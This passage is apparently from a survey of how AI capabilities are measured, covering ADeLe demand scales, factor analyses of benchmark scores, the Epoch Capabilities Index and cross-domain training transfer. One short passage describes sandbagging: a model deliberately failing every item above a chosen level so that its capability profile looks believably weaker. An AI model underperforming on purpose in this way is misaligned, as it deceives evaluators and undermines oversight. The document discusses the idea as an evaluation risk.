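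A simpler method needs no training. It subtracts each demand from the model's ability on that scale, turns the differences into probabilities with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and averages them. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88.

The ordinary average is 0.67, despite the large shortfall on the second scale. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together) is 0.52. Using the lowest number, 0.12, would let the weakest capability alone determine the result. In tests with all the scales and unguessability, a mean between the ordinary and geometric means worked best, with an AUROC of 0.76. The ordinary and geometric means both scored 0.74, so the results do not establish how far strength in one capability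 can make up for weakness in another.

### Task length as a confound or a measure

None of the 18 scales rates autonomy. Every item is a text question, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the tasks require interaction or decisions that adapt to new circumstances. The nearest scale is volume, which rates how long a task takes a person, and they classify it as extraneous. METR's time horizon, by contrast, uses that time as the measure of what a model can do.

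The case for treating length as a confound is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each addition right 99 per cent of the time will complete a worksheet of 100 additions without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ignored length would wrongly conclude that the model was bad at addition.

METR's tasks are different because METR excludes collections of separate problems. A longer task requires the model to keep track of more and to fix more of its own mistakes. These abilities are part of autonomy, so removing the effect of length would remove much of what METR wants to measure. On the volume scale, a set of unrelated sums and a single connected problem would get the same rating if they took a person the same time. A separate rating of how much each step depends on earlier ones would help distinguish the two.

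The ADeLe Team notes that METR published its method a few weeks after the ADeLe preprint. The team argues that one dimension explains and predicts much less than many dimensions do. METR's results support this, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of about the same length.

The team also describes volume as a very predictive scale, but it ranked only eighth out of 19 measures in the *Nature* supplement, where Zhou and colleagues shuffled each measure's values to see how much the predictions worsened. Volume might rank higher in a set that included tasks lasting hours or days. Treating length as a confound seems right for short questions, but the ADeLe results provide little evidence about long projects.

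### Newer models and later scales

All 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. The most accurate of the 15, o1 from December 2024, got 84 per cent of the items right, and today's leading models would probably fail too few to give a reliable curve. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would extend the scales without changing the old ratings, by dividing the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Microsoft says the method can also be extended to systems that handle images or control robots.

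*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's secondary authors, anticipates scales for propensities, which could help in safety evaluations. Zhou and colleagues warn that such scales may need a different design, because both extremes of a propensity can be bad. They also point out that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to make a model seem weaker than it is. If the model deliberately failed every item above a chosen level, its profile would look believable.

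Prunty and colleagues made the largest extension so far, adding 18 new scales for capabilities that people use at work. The scales cover memory, executive control (managing attention and effort in pursuit of a goal), understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. The memory and executive control scales come closer to what a long task requires than anything in the original set. The team rated existing benchmark items on the new scales and used them to profile six AI systems. Performance varied more across capabilities than across model families.

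They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. Rating real work tasks directly would have been better, but no suitable collection of tasks exists for most jobs. The employees rated only relative importance, so the study can identify promising tasks for a trial but cannot show whether a system has the level of capability a task demands.

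## Whether benchmark scores fall into separate factors

Factor analysis uses only the scores, whereas ADeLe starts from judgements about what each item demands. If models that do well on one recall test usually do well on other recall tests, but not always on reasoning tests, knowledge and reasoning probably vary separately across models.

### From correlations to factors

Suppose four models take two tests of recall and two of reasoning, with these scores in per cent:

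| Model | Recall 1 | Recall 2 | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 36 | 24 | 56 | 44 |
| C | 44 | 56 | 64 | 76 |
| D | 92 | 88 | 72 | 68 |

The two recall tests correlate at 0.94, and so do the two reasoning tests. The recall tests correlate with the reasoning tests at only 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the pair.

Principal component analysis summarises such a table by putting the tests on a common scale and finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Here, that sum gives all four tests equal weight and captures 81 per cent of the variation. The second component, which captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, is the difference between recall and reasoning and accounts for another 16 per cent.

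A test's loading on a component is the correlation between the two. All four tests load at 0.90 on the general component. The recall tests load at 0.40 on the second component, and the reasoning tests load at −0.40.

Models can have very different profiles even when the general component is large, as it is here at 81 per cent. Models A and B both average 30 per cent on recall, but on reasoning A averages 10 per cent and B averages 50 per cent.

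Rotating the two components by 45 degrees gives a different description of the same scores, with a recall factor and a reasoning factor in place of "general ability" and "recall minus reasoning". Each test then loads at 0.92 on its own factor and 0.35 on the other, and each factor accounts for 48 per cent of the variation. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well, so we cannot tell from the scores which is right. Researchers usually pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret, and some rotations let the factors correlate with each other.

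Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variation that tests share, and treats the rest as specific to each test or as error. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Kearns prefers this method to principal components for studying common causes, and suspects it also predicts results on new benchmarks better.

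With either method, the result depends on which models take the tests. If a fifth model scored 20 per cent on Recall 1 and 90 per cent on Reasoning 1, the correlation between those two tests would fall from 0.68 to 0.21. ADeLe's ability estimates do not depend on which other models are tested.

### Choosing the number of factors and naming them

One common rule keeps a component only if it explains more variation than a single test contributes. With four tests, the cutoff is 25 per cent, so the rule would discard the component that separates recall from reasoning in the table above. Another method, parallel analysis, generates random scores for the same number of models and tests and keeps the components larger than those in the random data. Researchers may also plot the components by size and look for the point where the curve flattens.

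These methods can leave more than one reasonable choice for the number of factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variation, but parallel analysis supported up to three. The researchers used three for their main results, although using two, or more than three, sometimes gave better predictions.

The calculation produces loadings but not names, so people name each factor by deciding what the tests with the highest loadings have in common. If a factor has high loadings for mathematics and science exams, the common element might be reasoning, academic knowledge or practice at exams. The first large studies of language models had this ambiguity.

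### Early studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A method that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These explained 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation in results. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51.

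None of the three was a knowledge factor. Before the analysis, Burnell had labelled each task with the main ability it tested, and the tasks labelled as domain knowledge loaded on different factors. WikiFact, a test of facts, loaded on comprehension, while TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had one of the highest loadings on reasoning. So did BBQ, a test of social bias. Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA and BBQ both require a model to work out the right answer instead of relying on stored associations. But two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor.

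The fit was also poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found much the same three factors. However, two versions of InstructGPT scored above 3 on reasoning, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two models account for more than three quarters of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly reflects how they differed from the other 27.

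Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge.

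The average correlation between tests was 0.73 for AI models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of this difference may be due to test length, since the tests often had hundreds or thousands of items and therefore less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability.

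The four expected factors did not appear. The model that included them produced negative variances for two of the factors, which is impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a model with only one factor did not fit well. The researchers note that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. Their final model had a general factor, which explained 65.6 per cent of the variation, and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They also had to allow for extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests.

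The test labels explain part of this failure. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, as fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, but at 0.83 to 0.86 with the knowledge tests. Correcting for measurement error would raise the 0.45 only to about 0.53, so error cannot explain the gap. HellaSwag therefore fails Campbell and Fiske's discriminant check as a reasoning test. These 12 tests did not separate the four abilities, but better tests might have.

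### The general factor in newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with 156 models and ten benchmarks that cover all three capabilities. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variation. Some of the loadings were:

| Benchmark | Main content | Loading |
|---|---|---|
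| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks in a terminal | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 0.825 |
| τ²-Bench | Conversations by agents that use tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions | 0.768 |

The agent benchmarks load on the general factor about as strongly as MMLU-Pro does. In this sample, a model's general level strongly predicts its performance on agent tasks, which is evidence against autonomy varying independently across models. But the general factor explains about 70 per cent of the variation in Terminal-Bench scores, a share found by squaring the benchmark's loading. The other 30 per cent could include some autonomy that the factor misses, as well as random error and the effects of different harnesses.

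Haznitrama and colleagues also found an exception to the general pattern. Ten models took an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic abstract reasoning test in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. For the six models with results on ARC-AGI-2, however, scores on the two puzzle tests correlated at 0.87. Six models are too few to establish a separate puzzle ability, but the result shows how a factor can go unnoticed if no benchmark in the set measures it.

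In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using scores from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They favoured a general factor with an additional factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, but hardly any higher on those specific to GPQA or BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers take this as evidence that knowledge benefits from size in a way that reasoning does not, even after accounting for general ability.

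This is a hint that knowledge varies separately, but a factor specific to one benchmark might reflect that benchmark's format, such as MMLU-Pro's ten options per question, as much as its subject. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Benchmark labels therefore explain only part of how the items group.

Reasoning models may have weakened the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. In the later group, another component seemed to contrast deep search for a solution with broad recall.

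That would fit ADeLe's finding that training models to think step by step improved some abilities much more than others. But four models can produce at most three components, so the first would often explain more than half of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. With all 22 models pooled, the first component explained 93 per cent of the variation. Pooling weak early models with strong recent ones increases the variation in overall level, which can hide differences among the recent models.

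### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a component analysis of a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance. Its largest weights were:

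| Benchmark | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agent tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agent tasks | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agent tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agent tasks | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Vision | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Vision | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component, called "Claudiness", if it does better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level suggests. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may therefore reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents, and not a general autonomy factor. Models from a different set of companies could have produced a different component.

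Epoch AI also filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This makes similar models look more alike than they may be, so it could hide some specialisation.

### One scale for all benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the general component to its logical conclusion by giving each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The expected score of a model with capability C is:

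score = σ(α(C − D))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier formulas. If D is 1.5 and α is 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 2 should score 73 per cent.

The method estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one. If enough other models were tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is. The original data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

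The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's total score instead of answers to individual items.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, but they use a single index for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores. It also explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. Models with longer horizons tended to do better on benchmarks in general. However, the index includes some agent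 tasks, so this does not show that a test of knowledge or reasoning alone could predict autonomy equally well.

The prediction errors show where models specialise. Several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than Ho and colleagues predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

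Epoch AI therefore also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These indexes separate subjects, not the three capabilities. A software engineering score still combines knowledge of programming, reasoning about code and the ability to complete the task.

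### Can one skill make up for another?

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities instead of one. Its usual formula for the probability of a correct answer is:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(Σ aₖθₖ − b)

Here θₖ is the model's ability on skill k, aₖ is how much the item depends on that skill, b is the item's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The symbol Σ means that the contributions of all the skills are added together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

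That is often unrealistic. A model that does not know the safe dose of a drug cannot find it by being very good at arithmetic. An alternative is to multiply a separate probability for each skill:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ − b₁) × σ(a₂θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose an item has four options, so c is 0.25, each a is 1, and every b is 0. The two formulas treat a lopsided model and a balanced one very differently:

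| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Additive formula | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 3 | −1 | 91% | 44% |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 91% | 65% |

The additive formula predicts the same result for these models on this item. The product formula predicts a much worse result for the lopsided model, because weak reasoning limits its success however much it knows. The earlier example of items that require recall and then inference also used a product, 0.9 × 0.5, to get a score of 0.45.

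The additive formula may still describe a benchmark's total score. If half the items need only recall and half need only reasoning, a model with perfect recall and no reasoning scores 50 per cent (ignoring guesses). So do a model with the opposite profile and one that succeeds half the time on each kind of item. Strength in one skill therefore makes up for weakness in the other in the total score, though not on any single item.

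### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026, researchers used the additive formula to extend the ECI to four abilities. They also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. A single scale cannot fit both people and models, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse.

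The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most purely:

| Axis | Examples of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and questions on hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old benchmarks |

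Of these analyses, this one came closest to finding a separate autonomy factor, but knowledge and reasoning shared an axis. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, ended up alongside largely recall-based questions about hazardous substances. On this axis, every model since 2023 outscored all the human groups. The researchers think this reflects how broadly models can recall facts more than their ability to do science. The only reasoning the analysis separated from knowledge was the kind abstract puzzles require.

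The fourth axis may reflect the age of the benchmarks and of the models tested on them, rather than a capability. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have results only for models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the positions of recent models on it come mostly from the statistical assumptions.

Those assumptions matter because only 6 per cent of the table was filled, with about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit the scores equally well. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, but the runs still disagreed. All ten runs agreed on the axes only after they also assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the last.

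Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on the agentic axis. A three-axis version did not converge on one solution, even with both assumptions. The four-axis version predicted withheld scores much better than a single axis, which is good evidence that one number leaves something out but much weaker evidence that these four are the right abilities.

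The split between puzzles and science may also come partly from including people in the analysis. People and models score very differently on these benchmarks, so the puzzle axis may partly reflect that difference. Repeating the analysis on a fuller table without the human groups would show how much models differ from each other along the same axis.

The researchers also tried the product formula, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two formulas worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. These results favour the additive formula for total scores from a sparse table. Whether a model can use one skill to make up for another on a single item is a separate question that requires item-level data.

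### What the choice of benchmarks can hide

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to test. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

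Item-level data can show that a benchmark measures something unexpected. Performance on BBQ, the test of social bias, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety, as Burnell and colleagues' results also suggested. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what to avoid relying on a stereotype about age. Within WildJailbreak, performance on harmful requests depended more on safety, while performance on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse depended more on reasoning.

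The result does not show that knowledge and reasoning are one ability. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, so a large difference between safety and everything else was likely to dominate. Ai2 classed the other six as tests of general reasoning, but they included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which also require a lot of knowledge. The "general reasoning" dimension therefore probably contains both knowledge and reasoning.

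Ai2's scores on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, do not isolate recall. Ai2 used WMDP as a safety benchmark, so a model scored higher by refusing or failing to answer. A model that knew the answer and withheld it got the same credit as one that did not know it. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower.

None of the benchmarks that Ai2 names involves a long task, so an autonomy factor was unlikely to appear. Adding SimpleQA, ARC-AGI and a set of agent tasks would make all three capabilities more likely to appear as separate factors. Each capability would need several benchmarks in different formats, because a factor that appears in only one benchmark could reflect that benchmark's format instead of a capability.

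## Why scores on the three capabilities rise together

Knowledge and reasoning scores can rise together even if the two capabilities have nothing in common, as long as something else improves both. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and so do newer ones. A correlation between two capabilities may therefore reflect little more than differences in the models' size and age.

Suppose eight models take a perfect test of knowledge and a perfect test of reasoning, with these scores in per cent:

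| Profile | Small model: knowledge | Small model: reasoning | Large model: knowledge | Large model: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at both | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Better at reasoning | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Better at knowledge | 30 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Better at both | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The correlation between knowledge and reasoning is zero among the four small models and zero among the four large ones. Across all eight it is 0.94, because every large model outscores every small one on both tests. If we subtract the average for models of the same size from each score, the correlation across all eight is zero.

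The correlation of 0.94 also depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. If the large models led by 10 points instead of 40, it would be 0.5.

### Controlling for model size

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between scores comes from model size. The data covered 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they swap places. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its parameter count and subtracted these predictions from the actual scores. The average correlation between what was left was 0.48.

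Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between scores, but much of it remains unexplained. The rest may not come from a shared ability, because models with the same number of parameters can still differ in age, training data and training method. Parameter count alone explained only 12 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores on individual subtasks.

Kearns went on to build what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, which changes ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It lets a model's size influence its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. It also transforms each score, because scores flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100 per cent. If c is the guessing rate, the core of the transformation is:

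transformed score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

On a true-or-false task, where c is 0.5, an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent counts twice as much as one from 70 to 75 per cent.

The share of the common variation that each factor explained depended heavily on the transformation:

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72% | 16% | 12% or less |
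| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The middle row gives reason to doubt Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and that including size shows it to be illusory. Transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding size then changed the shares by no more than a point. All three new factors still rose with size, which explained 55 per cent of the variation in one of them, compared with 47 per cent for the original dominant factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so finding three does not mean that they vary independently.

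Including size improved two measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity. The evidence that it improves prediction is weaker. Kearns left out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80 per cent of models to predict the results of the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the difference came from one subtask, Temporal sequences.

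The three factors roughly corresponded to simple counting and parsing, understanding meaning (such as spotting sarcasm), and reasoning that requires keeping track of several steps. All the subtasks were multiple choice, so none of the factors represents autonomy.

### Comparing models from different years

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Models' rankings agree almost as well across categories as within them. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures do not directly compare knowledge, reasoning and autonomy.

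Epoch AI warns that how closely benchmark rankings agree depends heavily on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The reading benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

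Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, but the average correlation fell to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Krakauer gives the original average correlation as 0.82, but this matches his figure for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90 per cent implies an average of about 0.87 for these five, so the correlation probably fell by more than he reports.

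Krakauer also argues that general ability in AI models suppresses specialised abilities. He subtracted the first component from the original scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that improving one ability weakens another.

The subtraction itself can explain that average. Here the first component was close to a simple average of the five benchmarks. If we subtract a model's average from each of its scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high one forces others to be low. For K benchmarks with equally variable remainders, the average correlation has to be:

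−1 / (K − 1) = −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

A model that scores 90 on one test and 80 on another may be excellent at both, even though the second score is below its own average. Individual pairs of tests are more informative than the average across pairs. After subtracting each model's average from its scores, competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, while GPQA Diamond and grade-school mathematics correlated at −0.80. This may point to a difference between hard and routine problems, but it is not evidence that improving at one makes a model worse at the other.

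### One ability or many investments

In its component analysis, Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers invest in them all.

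AI systems have been both narrow and general at different times. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models had only learned to predict the next word of text from the web, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

If the deep explanation is right, training on one kind of task should improve performance on very different ones, and a benchmark for an unusual skill should rank models in much the same order as existing benchmarks. The contingent explanation implies that models will improve mostly at the tasks developers work on and lag at those they neglect. Claude models tend to do well on agent tasks but less well on advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI thinks slightly favours the contingent explanation. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though developers might spend the money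 even if the training transferred well to other tasks.

Testing an unusual skill is hard because outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models look more uneven than they are.

A third possible explanation comes from psychology. Krakauer mentions Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that the general factor in human tests results from overlap between the processes that different tests draw on. If two tasks each depended equally on 100 small, unrelated skills and shared 50 of them, scores on the two tasks would correlate at 0.5 without any single general ability. Training on one task would improve the other only by improving the shared skills.

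### Does training on one task improve others?

Some experiments seem to support the deep explanation. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small model on games and found that it improved by 21.8 per cent on algebra and 13.1 per cent on "cognition" tasks, even though it remained poor at the games. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. But rewards from a program that checks answers produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts the researchers used.

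Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared four kinds of training on the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives the gain in percentage points on each test:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

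Each of the four kinds of training greatly improved mathematics. Logic and puzzles improved much more with their own training than with any other. A single underlying ability would not easily explain this difference.

Some of the gains across subjects may come from answering in the right format more often, rather than from better reasoning. The model started at about 10 per cent on GPQA, far below the 25 per cent it would get by guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics, it still scored below 20 per cent, so better formatting could account for the entire improvement.

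Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, addressed this problem more carefully by training each model until its accuracy stopped rising and repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model that was better at following instructions. The pattern was similar. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other subjects, while logic, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables mostly needed their own training data.

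The researchers suggest that the first three subjects were common in the model's original training data, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out skills the model already has. They cite earlier experiments in which even random or wrong rewards improved performance, especially in Qwen models. Yang, Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and both teams used Qwen models. If they are right, the improvement in mathematics after training on logic is not evidence that the model learned a general skill.

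The same training can also affect models differently. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

To find out why, they compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7 per cent of the new answers used a strategy that had not appeared before training. The researchers propose that training mainly changes which strategies a model prefers, so tasks that need a favoured strategy become easier and those that need a neglected one become harder. This explains both transfer and forgetting, and it is close to Thomson's idea of overlapping skills.

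Other studies also found that transfer is uneven. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models trained on mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks, and that reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised training. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found differences in transfer between subjects that were large enough to use in deciding what a model should practise next. These results fit skills that are partly shared and partly separate better than they fit either of Epoch AI's two extremes.

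### Changing one cause at a time

Released models differ in size, data, age and training at once. Researchers can statistically control only for the differences they have measured, so Kearns makes no causal claim. In an experiment, researchers can train several models that differ in just one respect. If the change improves reasoning and leaves knowledge unchanged, the two must have at least partly separate causes, even if they correlate closely among released models.

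In the transfer experiments, improving one kind of reasoning sometimes damaged another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on either a broad set of mathematics problems or only the harder ones. Training on only the harder ones raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent but lowered its score on simple programming tasks from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent, about what it would get by guessing. The reverse order gave 40.8 per cent.

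Experiments that change a model's design come closer to separating knowledge from reasoning. In a "mixture of experts" model, each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts gives the model more parameters for storing facts with little extra computation per token. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about networks of connected points, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider ordinary model can solve them easily.

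*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and trained every model on the same amount of text. More experts steadily improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. On grade-school mathematics problems, more experts improved results up to a point, then worsened them. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed this difference. HellaSwag, which Ilić and Gignac had classed as a test of fluid reasoning, again behaved like a knowledge test.

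Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, held the computing budget fixed instead. The cost of training is roughly:

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Roberts and colleagues found that extra parameters helped more with answering factual questions, while extra data helped more with writing code. A developer choosing between these options may therefore have to trade some of one skill for more of the other.

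The difference in the best model size for factual questions and code might simply have reflected how much of the training data was code. The researchers therefore varied that share from about 11 to more than 80 per cent, and varied the share of fact-rich text in much the same way. A larger share of relevant data increased the best model size for each skill, but at equal shares, factual questions still favoured larger models than code did. The main weakness is that the study uses code to measure reasoning, although writing code also requires knowledge of programming languages.

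Repeating a model's layers has the opposite effect to adding experts, because it increases computation without adding much storage. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, compared small models on common-sense questions, which depend partly on stored knowledge, and on mathematics. For mathematics, they measured how many bits each model needed to encode the correct answer, so lower numbers are better:

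| Model | Common-sense accuracy | Mathematics (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, each used up to three times | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| The same, with extra memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 different layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |

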